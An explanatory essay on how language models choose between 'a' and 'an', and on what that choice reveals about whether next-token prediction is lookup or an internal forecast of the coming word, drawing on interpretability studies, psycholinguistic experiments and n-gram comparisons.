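# How language models choose between "a" and "an", and whether next-token prediction is lookup or mechanism

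## Why does the choice between "a" and "an" test a language model?

The English indefinite article is "a" or "an" depending on the first sound of the next word, as in "a banana" and "an apple". A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text from left to right in small pieces, so it has to write the article before the word that determines it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the text may well continue with "an accountant", but the model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant".

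A language model must choose between "a" and "an" before the word that determines the choice appears. This makes the choice useful in the dispute over whether language models predict text by retrieving remembered pieces of it or by general internal steps that also work on unfamiliar text. Most predictions are too open-ended to provide much evidence either way. With the article, only two forms compete, under a rule that linguists understand well. An experimenter can therefore state precisely what information a correct choice needs, and then look for it inside the model.

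### Next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text, called its context, and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. An explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little", which nearly any English speaker would continue with "lamb". A model that has learned from enough English text also gives "lamb" a high probability. During training, the model receives the word "Mary" and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training program compares these with the word that follows in the text, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that "had" would get more probability next time. It then repeats this with "Mary had", and so on through an enormous quantity of text.

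The penalty for a guess depends on the probability the model gave to the right word, whether or not that word was its first choice. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of this probability, and its average over many texts is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "an" follows a certain kind of context 45 times in 100, the best probability to give it is 45 per cent, even though "a" is more likely. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies is well calibrated.

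The pieces in which a model reads and writes are tokens. A token is often a whole word together with the space before it, while a long or rare word may take up several. "A" and "an" are single tokens in the three small models at the centre of the work by Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection*, so that the choice of article comes down to one prediction. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit z(i), and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

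P(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable. The token with the highest probability is the top-1 prediction. A program can always choose that token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the program adds the token to the context and the model predicts the next one, without going back to change an article already in the context.

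### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the experiments on "a" and "an" refer to a transformer's parts by name. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running internal state at one position in the text, to which each layer of the network adds its output. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta that Kim and Lee also examined, has 80 layers, and each of its embeddings has 8,192 numbers.

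Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (also called the feed-forward part). Attention brings in information from earlier positions. At the word "is" in the example above, it can fetch what the model has computed at "financial" and "records". The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the state and adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of the response, to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, a single neuron accounts for part of the preference for "an". After the last layer, the unembedding compares the state with a stored list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and a closer match gives a higher logit. Some models, including the three small ones just mentioned, use the same table of numbers for the embedding and the unembedding.

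Information passes only from earlier positions to later ones, so the state at "is" can draw only on "is" and everything before it. For that state to favour "an" because the sentence is probably about an accountant, the model has to derive something about accountants at that point from the description of the job.

### What decides the form of the article

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word. "University" takes "a" because it starts with the consonant sound of "you", and "hour" takes "an" because its "h" is silent. Spelling is still a very good guide. Kim and Lee collected the tokens that follow "a" or "an" in English Wikipedia, keeping those that occurred at least 30 times and took the same article in at least 95 per cent of cases. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models they used, the first letter gave the right article for 8,934 of these tokens and the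 wrong one for 41. A test on ordinary words therefore cannot show whether a model follows sounds or letters, so the few exceptions ("honor", "heir", "one", "unique") matter more in the experiments than their number would suggest.

A text-only model has no direct access to sound. It also does not receive the letters of a word in any obvious form, since the token for "hour" is one entry in a long vocabulary. Its training text does, however, contain a great many examples of which article comes before which word.

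The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the sound of the next word, so it is "a kite" but "an old kite". That next word is called the trigger word, and it is usually not a noun. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) reports that in two large collections of American and British English, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only 33 per cent of the time. "An" indicates only that the next word starts with a vowel sound, whereas the Spanish "el" indicates that a masculine noun is coming, however many words stand in between.

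The rule is less clear when something interrupts the phrase. In the blog post *Prescient 'an'*, Zuraw quotes the novelist Julian Barnes in the *New Yorker*, "an–to me–even more peculiar exchange", where the article agrees with "even" rather than "to". Some writers may ignore a parenthesis when they choose the article. Or Barnes may have written "an even more peculiar exchange", inserted "to me" later and forgotten to change the article, a slip that a program doesn't make if it only adds words to the end of a text. Zuraw was equally unsure about hesitations, as in "It's a(n), um, strong argument". Such cases are too rare to affect the experiments, but they mean that a small amount of training text breaks the simple form of the rule.

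A language model must choose between "a" and "an" before it has produced the next word, even though the right choice depends on that word's opening sound. When the noun phrase is already complete, the choice is easy, and a pronunciation dictionary is nearly enough to make it. *Automated Postediting of Documents*, a 1994 paper on choosing articles by computer, treats it as a final step, after the harder decision of whether to use "the" instead.

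### From expected words to the probability of "an"

An exact relation holds between the article and the words that might follow it. Let r be the probability that an indefinite article of either form comes next, and let q(w) be the probability that, if one does, the word after it is w. Any continuation that starts with "an" must go on with some vowel-initial word, and two different words cannot both fill the place, so the probabilities simply add up:

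P(an) = r × Σ q(w), summed over all vowel-initial words w

P(a) = r × Σ q(w), summed over all consonant-initial words w

The two sums together make 1, which means that P(a) + P(an) = r. Dividing the first line by r gives

P(an) / (P(a) + P(an)) = Σ q(w), summed over all vowel-initial words w.

In other words, the share of "an" among indefinite articles equals the summed probability of all vowel-initial trigger words. (The formula neglects parentheses of Barnes's kind, and the odd case in which the token "an" is the beginning of a longer word.)

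Hanna and Ameisen (2026) wrote the sentence about financial records to elicit "an accountant" in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indefinite article follows "Someone who handles financial records is" with probability 0.9, and that one of five words follows the article.

| Next word (invented numbers) | q(w) | Article | 0.9 × q(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.40 | an | 0.360 |
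| bookkeeper | 0.30 | a | 0.270 |
| certified | 0.20 | a | 0.180 |
| auditor | 0.05 | an | 0.045 |
| clerk | 0.05 | a | 0.045 |

Adding up the rows for each article gives P(an) = 0.405 and P(a) = 0.495. The remaining 0.1 belongs to continuations without an indefinite article, such as "responsible". A well-calibrated model would therefore be correct to rank "a" first, even though "accountant" is the most likely word after the article by a clear margin. The gap between the two articles is small, about 0.2 in logits in favor of "a".

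The row for "certified" adds slightly to the problem, because the word would probably lead to "certified accountant" or "certified public accountant". If so, the noun "accountant" has a total probability of 0.60, yet "a" is still more likely than "an". An experimenter who looks only at the expected noun would conclude that the model had failed.

If the program now writes its top-1 prediction at every step, it never writes "accountant". After "a", only the words that start with a consonant sound fit, and their probabilities rise proportionally, to 0.55 for "bookkeeper", 0.36 for "certified" and 0.09 for "clerk". The output is "a bookkeeper", which is good English, even though "accountant" was the likeliest word one step earlier.

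Correct grammar is therefore weak evidence that a model anticipates anything. A model could pick the article at a fixed rate, regardless of context, and then pick a word that fits. It would never write "a accountant", but it would produce some words too often and others too rarely. *Automated Postediting of Documents* reports that "a" makes up 28.2 per cent of English articles, "an" 4.6 per cent and "the" the rest, so "an" is about 14 per cent of the indefinite ones. At that fixed rate, in the invented example, the model would write "accountant" after only 12 per cent of indefinite articles instead of 40, and "bookkeeper" after 47 per cent instead of 30. Training works against such a model, because the model incurs a heavy penalty at the article for every "an accountant" in the training text.

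Because "an" makes up only 14 per cent of indefinite articles, a program that always answers "a" is right in 86 per cent of cases. An informative measurement therefore has to look at "an" separately, and preferably at its probability rather than at whether it is the top prediction. Leaving aside contexts where a third token beats both, the top-1 prediction is "a" when the share of "an" is below one half and "an" when it is above. Over a hundred contexts like the invented one, a perfectly calibrated model would never have "an" as its top-1 prediction, although about 45 of every hundred indefinite articles in the corresponding real text would be "an". Top-1 counts therefore understate how much a model's predictions reflect the rarer form.

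Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured recall, the fraction of items calling for a given article on which the model predicts that article as the next token. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every size, which the base rate alone could produce. Recall of "an" was above 0.8 only for the largest model. The two smallest, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an", and the sizes in between improved smoothly. These scores cannot establish that the smallest models have no information about the coming word, because a model that gives "an" a probability of 5 per cent on every item gets the same recall as one that gives it 45 per cent. But Hanna and Ameisen wrote their sentences to point to one particular word, and the largest model's success suggests that the context usually favours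 that word quite strongly. The small models' failures are therefore unlikely to be just an artefact of counting only the top prediction, though the size of those failures remains uncertain.

The formula is also hard to use as a test, because a model gives no separate list of trigger words when it chooses the article. One can reconstruct q(w) by multiplying the probability of each article by the probability of w after that article. But then any model that obeys the rule once the article is in place, including the fixed-rate model above, satisfies the equation automatically. The equation tests the model only when the expected word comes from another source: people's completions of the sentence, the model's own answer to a wording that needs no article, or its internal state just before the article.

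### The same inference about human readers

Psychologists used people's completions in this way well before anyone asked the question of language models. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) recorded the brain activity of 32 people as they read sentences word by word. As Nieuwland and colleagues describe the design, 86 per cent of people continue "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" with "a", and 89 per cent then add "kite". These percentages are the words' cloze probabilities. Some readers saw "an airplane" instead. The researchers measured the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the word is easier to process. It was smaller for more probable articles as well as for more probable nouns. Since "a" and "an" do not differ in meaning, they concluded that readers anticipate the coming word down to its first sound. Nieuwland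 and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants. They found the noun effect again, with a difference of 2.22 microvolts between cloze probabilities of 0 and 100 per cent. The article effect was 0.29 microvolts, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.67, so it was not reliably different from zero, although the same participants did react to outright errors such as "an kite". The original group responded in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, where Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) reanalysed their own data from three experiments. With 88 participants and about 12,000 trials, they found a small effect of the predicted kind roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after the article. The analysis was openly exploratory and used no new recordings, so it hardly outweighs the larger replication. In *Evaluating the compatibility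 of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, Copeland and Payne (2026) still regard the effect as small and hard to replicate, and ask for more evidence on when it occurs.

Part of the trouble is specific to people, because the brain response is a faint and indirect sign of expectation. Anyone with access to a language model can read its probability for "an" directly, for as many sentences as they like and with one word changed at a time. Another part of the trouble also applies to models. Nieuwland and colleagues point out that an unexpected "an" does not rule out the kite, because "an old kite" remains possible, and readers may still expect the noun, only a word later. Similarly, a high probability of "an" in a language model may reflect an expected noun, or an adjective before a noun that begins with a consonant.

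## What do the lookup and mechanism accounts each predict?

Quite different processes can give a model the same probability for "an". People usually divide these processes into lookup and mechanism, but they use "lookup" for several different claims. *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald, 2023) finds some truth in the claim that language models are "just" massive look-up tables, but objects that it brings in further claims, such as that the models only memorise by rote and fail on anything unlike their training data. Someone who calls a model a lookup table may mean that it has stored the exact sentence, that it compares the sentence with similar ones, or only that it has learned which words tend to come before "an". An experiment can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

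It is therefore better to distinguish four accounts: exact lookup, similarity lookup, direct association and forecast. They are idealised, and a real network may combine them. In the invented example, 45 per cent of the indefinite articles after "Someone who handles financial records is" were "an". A network that works in any of these four ways can produce that figure.

### Exact lookup

On the lookup account, the training text contained the opening of the sentence, and the model stored what came next. Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" appeared 9 times before "an" and 11 times before "a". The model would find that entry and return a 45 per cent chance that the article is "an", without using any information about accountants or sounds.

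The best-known lookup machine is imaginary. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, uses it to argue against the idea that anything able to hold a sensible conversation is intelligent. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team going through them all and keeping those in which at least one party talks sensibly. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is over. The machine gives a sensible reply to anything, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays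 chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other.

Block concluded that no amount of behavioural evidence can settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on the process inside. Output alone likewise cannot settle whether a model chooses between "a" and "an" by lookup or by mechanism. A table that listed the right probability of "an" for every possible context of up to a thousand words would match a perfect forecaster on every test of output. Shieber replies to Block, in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that no memorising machine could pass a conversation test of intelligence, partly because there is a limit to how much anything can store.

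In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating Block's machine as the null hypothesis for language models, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. They think the evidence does overturn it, but they take it seriously because neural networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn.

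The lookup hypothesis is testable because a language model gets its entries only from its training text, whereas Block's programmers fill in every sensible conversation beforehand. Any context missing from the training text has no entry. In one prompt, Hanna and Ameisen put "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist." in front of the sentence about financial records, and probably no one had written those two sentences in a row before. Exact lookup then needs a fallback. It can drop words from the beginning until the rest matches something, as many n-gram models do. But the last three words, "financial records is", also occur in sentences unrelated to occupations, such as "The purpose of financial records is". If no useful match remains, the fallback is the overall frequency of "an", about 14 per cent of indefinite articles.

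### Similarity lookup

The model may instead compare the sentence with many stored ones and choose whichever of "a" and "an" is more common among the closest matches. Four invented cases show how this would work.

| Stored context (invented) | Similarity | Article that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who keeps financial records is | 0.90 | a (bookkeeper) |
| Someone who files medical records is | 0.75 | a (clerk) |
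| The person who checks our financial records is | 0.75 | an (auditor) |
| Someone who handles other people's tax returns is | 0.60 | an (accountant) |

The votes for "an" total 1.35 out of 3.00, which is again 45 per cent. The procedure works on new sentences without using the fact that "auditor" and "accountant" both begin with a vowel sound, because each stored case has an article attached.

The lookup account's prediction depends on how similarity is measured. If similarity means shared words, medical records are close to financial records, and the clerk example gets a large vote. If the model instead compares contexts by their internal states late in the network, two contexts may count as similar because the same noun is likely to follow both. The vote is then hard to distinguish from a forecast of that noun.

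Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, work with a standard mathematical form of this idea, called kernel regression. For a new input x, the prediction is

f(x) = Σ w(ν) × K(x, x(ν)), summed over all training cases ν.

K measures how similar x is to a training case, and w is the weight that training gives to that case. If "an" counts as +1 and "a" as −1, a positive f predicts "an" and a negative f predicts "a". Farné and colleagues also draw on an older result about simple two-layer networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed and the second layer's are trained. As such a network becomes infinitely wide, its predictions become those of kernel regression with a matching K. It then responds exactly as if it compared the input with every training case, even though it contains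 no list of them. Failing to find stored sentences inside a model therefore doesn't refute similarity lookup, and predictions that fit a weighted vote don't prove that the model stores its cases one by one.

Millière and Buckner favour a view close to this account. They hold that language models flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new outputs, and that interpolation between learned vectors may explain why this works so well. Whether that counts as lookup or mechanism is largely a question of terminology until someone specifies what the patterns are.

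### Direct association

In a text about an apple tree, "an" is more common than usual because the phrase "an apple" appears more often. A model could learn this just from how often "an" appears in such texts. The words "apple tree" would then raise the score of "an" without any internal state that represents the upcoming noun.

The simplest version adds up a contribution from each cue word c in the context:

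z(an) − z(a) = b + Σ w(c)

The constant b reflects how rare "an" is overall. Because "an" makes up 14 per cent of indefinite articles, b is about −1.8. If "financial" adds 0.9 and "records" adds 0.7 (both invented values), the difference comes to −0.2, which softmax converts to a 45 per cent share for "an". The weights are positive because writing about finance often uses words that take "an", such as "accountant", "audit", "account" and "investment".

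A model that chooses the article by direct association with earlier words goes wrong when those words suggest a different article from the one the noun needs. In "The accountant hired someone to bake bread. That person is", the word "accountant" makes "an" more likely, although the likely noun is "baker". Treating "bake bread" as a strong cue for "a" fixes this, and a large network could learn very many such combinations. With enough of them, direct association gives the right article in nearly every ordinary sentence, but the model still lacks an intermediate state that represents "baker" and is used to predict both the article and the noun.

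### Correlations that imitate foresight

Derek Shiller argued carefully for direct association in *Anticipation in LLMs*, a post about GPT-3 and GPT-4 written between March 2023 and April 2024. As a judgement on what models can do, it is now of historical interest. Shiller was looking for "anticipation", in which a model reasons about possible continuations in order to predict the next token. He had expected poetry to be a clear case. In a poem by GPT-3 about an angry turtle, one line ends in "true" and the next in "he'll be friends with you". Few other rhymes for "true" (he lists "hue", "stew" and "queue") could naturally follow "with", so the model seems to have chosen "you" in advance and worded the line to lead up to it.

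Shiller gives a simpler explanation. In poems, a line ending in "true" often comes before a line ending in "you", and lines ending in "you" tend to contain other words that lead up to it. A model can learn that such words follow "true". Once it has written a few of them, more become likely, and after "with" the word "you" is an obvious guess. He imagines training a model on poems with the second word of every rhyming pair removed. The model might still follow a line ending in "true" with one that seems to lead up to "you".

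The same thought experiment applies to articles if the word after every "a" and "an" is deleted from the training text. "Someone who handles financial records is an" would remain, and a model could learn from many such fragments to give "an" the right probability there without ever seeing the word that follows an article. Choosing "an" correctly therefore doesn't prove that the model predicted the word after it.

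Shiller also had evidence that GPT-4 did not anticipate, but this evidence is weaker. He defined three functions (square a number, add 2, multiply by 3) and asked for an order that turns 4 into 50. The solution is to square, multiply by 3 and add 2. GPT-4 proposed an order that gives 196, though it computed that result correctly when asked directly. It also failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", apparently because it used "saw" as a verb and then had no place for "broke". In the turtle poem, the second word of a rhyme fitted the subject less well than the first, as with "tell" after "shell". Both puzzles require a search through several orders before the first word is written, whereas choosing "a" or "an" requires only a good guess at one word. Shiller allowed that models may anticipate in some tasks and not in others, and he found that GPT-4 could solve the function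 puzzles if told to try several orders in writing first.

Later work on poetry supports his caution. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across language models, notes that limited planning is enough to produce acceptable rhythm and rhyme, since earlier programs did so with fairly simple tools. The failures occurred in GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the argument about correlation applies to any model because it concerns what one can infer from output alone.

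### Forecast

On the fourth account, the model uses "handles financial records" to work out which nouns are likely to follow, and its internal state at "is" represents "accountant" strongly and "bookkeeper", "auditor" and others more weakly. From this state it detects that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound, a property shared by "auditor", "apple" and "hour". It then raises the probability of "an" according to the total probability of the predicted words with that property. In the invented example that total is 0.45, so this account also gives "an" a probability of 45 per cent. All this happens at one position in a single pass through the layers, so the noun must be represented some layers before the last to influence the article.

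Hanna and Ameisen speak of planning only if a representation of a coming word causes the model both to produce that word later and to produce a context that suits it. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and deleting that representation may prevent "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would come next whatever the name of the city, so the representation probably does not help cause "is", as planning would require. With the article, the representation of "accountant" has to help cause the model to produce "an" one word earlier.

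In accounts between lookup and mechanism, the model represents the noun but has no general way of getting from noun to article. It may have stored a separate link for each word, from "accountant" to "an" and from "bookkeeper" to "a". This is the item-specific memorisation that Kim and Lee contrast with rule-like generalisation. Alternatively, the internal direction for "accountant" may happen to point partly towards "an" and so raise the article's score directly. Hanna and Ameisen set out to test this possibility. They also consider that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit spread over two tokens, with "an" as the first.

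A general property is not necessarily a rule in the grammarian's sense. Kim and Lee say in a footnote that "rule-like" describes the model's behaviour, and that their experiments do not show whether it applies a symbolic rule. The model might instead extend the pattern to new words by analogy with stored words.

### Why a forecast also needs memory

The model has to learn from text that English calls a person who handles financial records an accountant, because the name can't be worked out from the words "handles", "financial" and "records". It also has to learn that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. Kim and Lee point out that a model can learn to choose the article directly from whether "a" or "an" precedes each token, while statements about pronunciation come from a different kind of text. The "vowel sound" inside a model may therefore be little more than a record of which words take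 "an".

The lookup and mechanism accounts differ in how they organise what a model stores. Suppose English had 1,000 occupations, each with 50 common descriptions. On either account, the model needs 50,000 links from descriptions to occupations to predict the occupation once the article is there. To choose the article, a lookup model needs another 50,000 links, from descriptions straight to articles. A model that forecasts the occupation before choosing the article needs only 1,000 more, from occupations to first sounds. Those 1,000 links also work in sentences without any description, such as "My sister married an accountant". This is a reason to expect training to favour forecasting, though it doesn't show that trained models do forecast.

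A network also doesn't need separate parts for rules and memories. Farné and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which most training cases get their label from a hidden rule and the rest get a random label. Nothing marks which labels are random, and the learner must both apply the rule to new cases and recall the random labels. They found that a single learner with enough spare capacity can do both. When the measure of similarity is fixed, the settings that work best for the rule can make recall worse, but in their experiments with images, deeper networks that learned their own representations largely avoided this conflict. These systems are far simpler than a language model, so the result shows only what is possible. In choosing between "a" and "an", one network could follow the first letter for "banana" and "apple" and store "hour" and "university" as exceptions.

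Both accounts therefore accept that models use memory, but they disagree about what a model stores (sentences, links between cues and articles, or facts about words) and how it uses this to process a new sentence.

### What would tell the accounts apart

In the table, "base rate" means the overall share of "an" among indefinite articles. The predictions are for the pure form of each account.

| Test | Exact lookup | Similarity lookup | Direct association | Forecast |
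|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context absent from the training text | A shorter match, or the base rate | Article of the nearest stored contexts | Article that the cue words favour | Article that suits the expected words |
| Nonce word expected next | Base rate | Article of the words it most resembles | Base rate, unless the nonce word itself acts as a cue | Article that suits its sound property |
| Spelling exceptions ("hour", "unique") | Right in stored contexts | Wrong if similarity means similar spelling | Right if the cues often preceded the correct article | Right if the shared property is sound, wrong if it is the first letter |
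| Rare words | Fails for lack of entries | Drifts towards the article of commoner neighbours | Fails if the cues seldom preceded the article | Right if the model can predict the word and has learned its sound |
| Typical error | Article from another sentence with the same last words | Article from a similar context with another noun | Article that suits a misleading cue | Article that suits a wrongly expected word |
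| Removal of training cases | Fails once the matching sentences are gone | Weakens as near cases disappear | Fails once the cues no longer precede the article | Survives if other text teaches the noun and its sound |
| Change to the represented noun | No effect | No effect, unless it changes which cases count as similar | No effect | Article changes to suit the new noun |
| One component reused across contexts | Not expected | A shared comparison, but none for vowel sounds | A shared component that raises "an" | A shared component that reads the sound of many nouns |

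Testing a model on a new context rules out little more than exact lookup, because the model could produce an answer under any of the other three accounts. The test is more informative if the experimenter keeps the cue words and changes the noun that should follow the article. "The accountant hired someone to bake bread. That person is" should be followed by "a", for "a baker", and "The baker hired someone to do the accounts. That person is" should be followed by "an", for "an accountant". A model that gets both right is not following "accountant" and "baker" as isolated cues, although it may still be using "bake bread" and "do the accounts".

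A model that chooses the right article for a nonce word cannot be using an article stored for that word, because nobody has written one before it. Nonce words are less useful for distinguishing direct association from a forecast. In Kim and Lee's test, the model translates a sentence containing the invented word, so it has already received the word when it chooses the article. A direct link from "a vowel-initial word in the source sentence" to "an" would be enough. Similarity lookup could also explain the result if the comparison gives heavy weight to whether a word begins with a vowel. Spelling exceptions do not separate the accounts either, because any of the four can explain success or failure on them, depending on what the model is assumed to store or compare.

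The errors of the smallest Qwen-3 models, which never chose "an", are compatible with every account in the table. Each account predicts that a model will default to the more common "a" when there is no entry, or when the votes, cues or forecast are too weak. A wrongly chosen "an" is more informative. If the model writes "an" in the sentence about the baker and then has to add an adjective, as in "an experienced baker", it probably followed a cue. If it continues with "accountant", it may have predicted the wrong person from the start. Confirming this requires checking what the model was predicting before it wrote the article.

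The most direct way to separate the forecast account from the others is to change the noun the model represents and nothing else. Replacing "accountant" with "baker" inside the model also changes the topic from finance to bread, which could affect the article if the model associates topics with articles. Replacing it with "bookkeeper" keeps the topic and changes the first sound. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun's representation directly raises the probability of "an" by strengthening that representation while holding the model's other features fixed. If the effect were entirely direct, this should raise the probability as much as strengthening the representation and letting the other features change.

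A component that works in many contexts may be strong or weak evidence for a mechanism, depending on where it sits in the network. Every account except pure exact lookup allows for a neuron near the end of the network that makes "an" more likely whenever something activates it. The words "apple tree" could activate that neuron directly, and so could a forecast of "apple". A component favours the forecast account only if it responds to the sound of many different expected nouns, regardless of which cues led the model to expect them.

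Removing cases from the training text would test what a model has to store. One version of the text would keep "an" after descriptions of accountants but delete the noun that follows, as in the variation on Shiller's thought experiment. Direct association should still work after this change, while a forecast would have to rely on whatever the model learns about accountants from the remaining text. Another version would delete every sentence in which such a description leads to an article, but keep "The accountant handles the financial records" and "She hired an accountant". Direct association should then fail, but a forecast should still work. The drawback is that each version requires training a model from the beginning. Exact lookup is much easier to test, because anyone with a large collection of text can build a program that only stores word sequences and measure how well it predicts.

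## How much prediction can stored word sequences reproduce?

An n-gram model predicts by exact lookup. It stores how often each sequence of tokens occurred in a collection of text and predicts from those counts alone. It has no representation of accountants or of vowel sounds, so its correct predictions don't require them. The case for lookup depends on how much an n-gram model gets right and how closely the output of transformers resembles predictions made from such counts.

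### Counting and backing off

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so "picked an" is a 2-gram. To estimate how probable a token w is after some context, the model divides one count by another:

P(w after context) = count(context + w) / count(context)

Suppose the text so far is "He climbed the apple tree and picked". The counts in this table are invented.

| End of the context | Occurrences | Then "a" | Then "an" | Then another word | "An" as a share of both articles |
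|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picked | 50,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 43,500 | 8% |
| and picked | 9,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 7,800 | 8% |
| tree and picked | 20 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 20% |
| apple tree and picked | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| the apple tree and picked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

A 2-gram model uses only "picked" as context, so it gives "a" a probability of 0.12 and "an" a probability of 0.01 whether the sentence is about an apple tree, a banana tree or a fight. A 5-gram model's context also includes "apple". The only article recorded after that context is "an", but the record consists of two sentences. With one more word of context, there are no recorded examples.

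The usual remedy is to back off to a shorter context that has a count. Here the model drops "He climbed the" and predicts from "apple tree and picked", so "an" gets 0.5 and "a" gets 0. An older variant backs off separately for each candidate word with a count of zero. For "a", it shortens the context to "tree and picked", which "a" follows 4 times out of 20, and assigns 0.2. The probabilities then add up to more than 1, so the model has to scale some of them down.

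The model gets "an" right in this example only because of one sentence. If that sentence had read "picked a ripe apple", the model would favour "a" just as strongly. The model also stores "apple tree" and "pear tree" as separate entries, so its counts for one don't help with the other.

### Sequences of any length

For a long time n-gram models rarely went beyond five tokens, because the tables become enormous. A 5-gram table for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) instead stored the text itself and an index of every position in it, sorted by the tokens that start there. All occurrences of "apple tree and picked" are therefore adjacent in the index, and the program counts them by finding the first and last and subtracting their places in the index. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average for a phrase of any length.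 The model can therefore start from the whole context and drop the earliest tokens only until the rest occurs in the text.

They tested the method on documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and took the counts from 360 billion tokens of the same collection. They first removed stored documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, since the program could otherwise have copied the answers. They scored a prediction as correct if the program gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The program was correct on 47 per cent of tokens, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. It was correct more than 75 per cent of the time when at least the last 15 tokens appeared in the same order in the stored text, but the median match was only six tokens long.

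This is an early result, from 2024, and the stored text was only about a hundredth of what the Qwen-3 models trained on, so a larger collection would probably do somewhat better. Nearly half of all tokens is already a lot for a program that only looks things up. Liu and colleagues found that it was good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that had already begun, as when "Tr" leads to "Trinity College". It was not very good at predicting the first token of a name, which requires a fact. Choosing between "a" and "an" before an occupation is more like predicting that first token.

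The 47 per cent also measures agreement with human writers, and a transformer might reach the same answers in some other way. In a second experiment, which bears more directly on transformers, the researchers mixed the program's probabilities with those of existing language models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Perplexity on the test documents fell from 6.51 to 5.85 for GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and from 14.08 to 10.79 for its much smaller relative GPT-Neo 125M. Both had trained on the Pile. If these networks had already worked by exact lookup in their training text, adding the same lookup from outside should have made little difference. The larger model improved less, possibly because bigger networks absorb more of the table. Preliminary experiments suggested that the mixture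 could make open-ended writing worse, because the lookup program sometimes proposed an irrelevant token and the text went off topic.

### Rules fitted to a transformer's output

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained transformers and compared their predictions with statistics of their training text to see how closely the predictions resemble counts. Nguyen trained one model, with 160 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and another, with 1.4 billion, on Wikipedia. Like the *Infini-gram* figures, the results are from 2024 and concern models that are small by current standards.

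Nguyen's rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. Each rule takes up to seven tokens from the end of the context and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. These choices give 378 different rules. A rule's probabilities come from finding every match in the training text and counting which tokens came next. For example, given "apple tree and picked", a rule with a wildcard for "tree" would also count what followed "apple orchard and picked". At each token of text that the model had not seen, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both gave the same most likely next token.

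| Rules available, up to seven tokens of context | Same top-1 prediction, TinyStories | Same top-1 prediction, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest match | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| A match of any length, chosen for each context | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, with tokens dropped | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, with wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the top row describes a procedure that could make predictions, because in the other rows someone has to know the transformer's answer before choosing the rule. This makes the figure people quote, in the bottom row, weaker support for lookup than it sounds. There, some simple pattern of counts gives the same answer as the transformer about 79 or 68 per cent of the time. But in the earlier table of counts, a rule that keeps "and picked" favours "a", while a rule that keeps "apple tree and picked" favours "an". One of these rules will agree with the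 transformer whichever article it prefers, so we can't tell from the agreement whether the transformer used the word "apple".

Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model's predictions rather than an explanation. Matching the top-1 prediction would be meaningless if there were one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting that word with certainty, because the best rule would always match. He therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the model's. On TinyStories, the average was 74 per cent with one token of context and 27 per cent with seven. The rules therefore do capture something real about the output, although more than a quarter of the probability is still on the wrong tokens.

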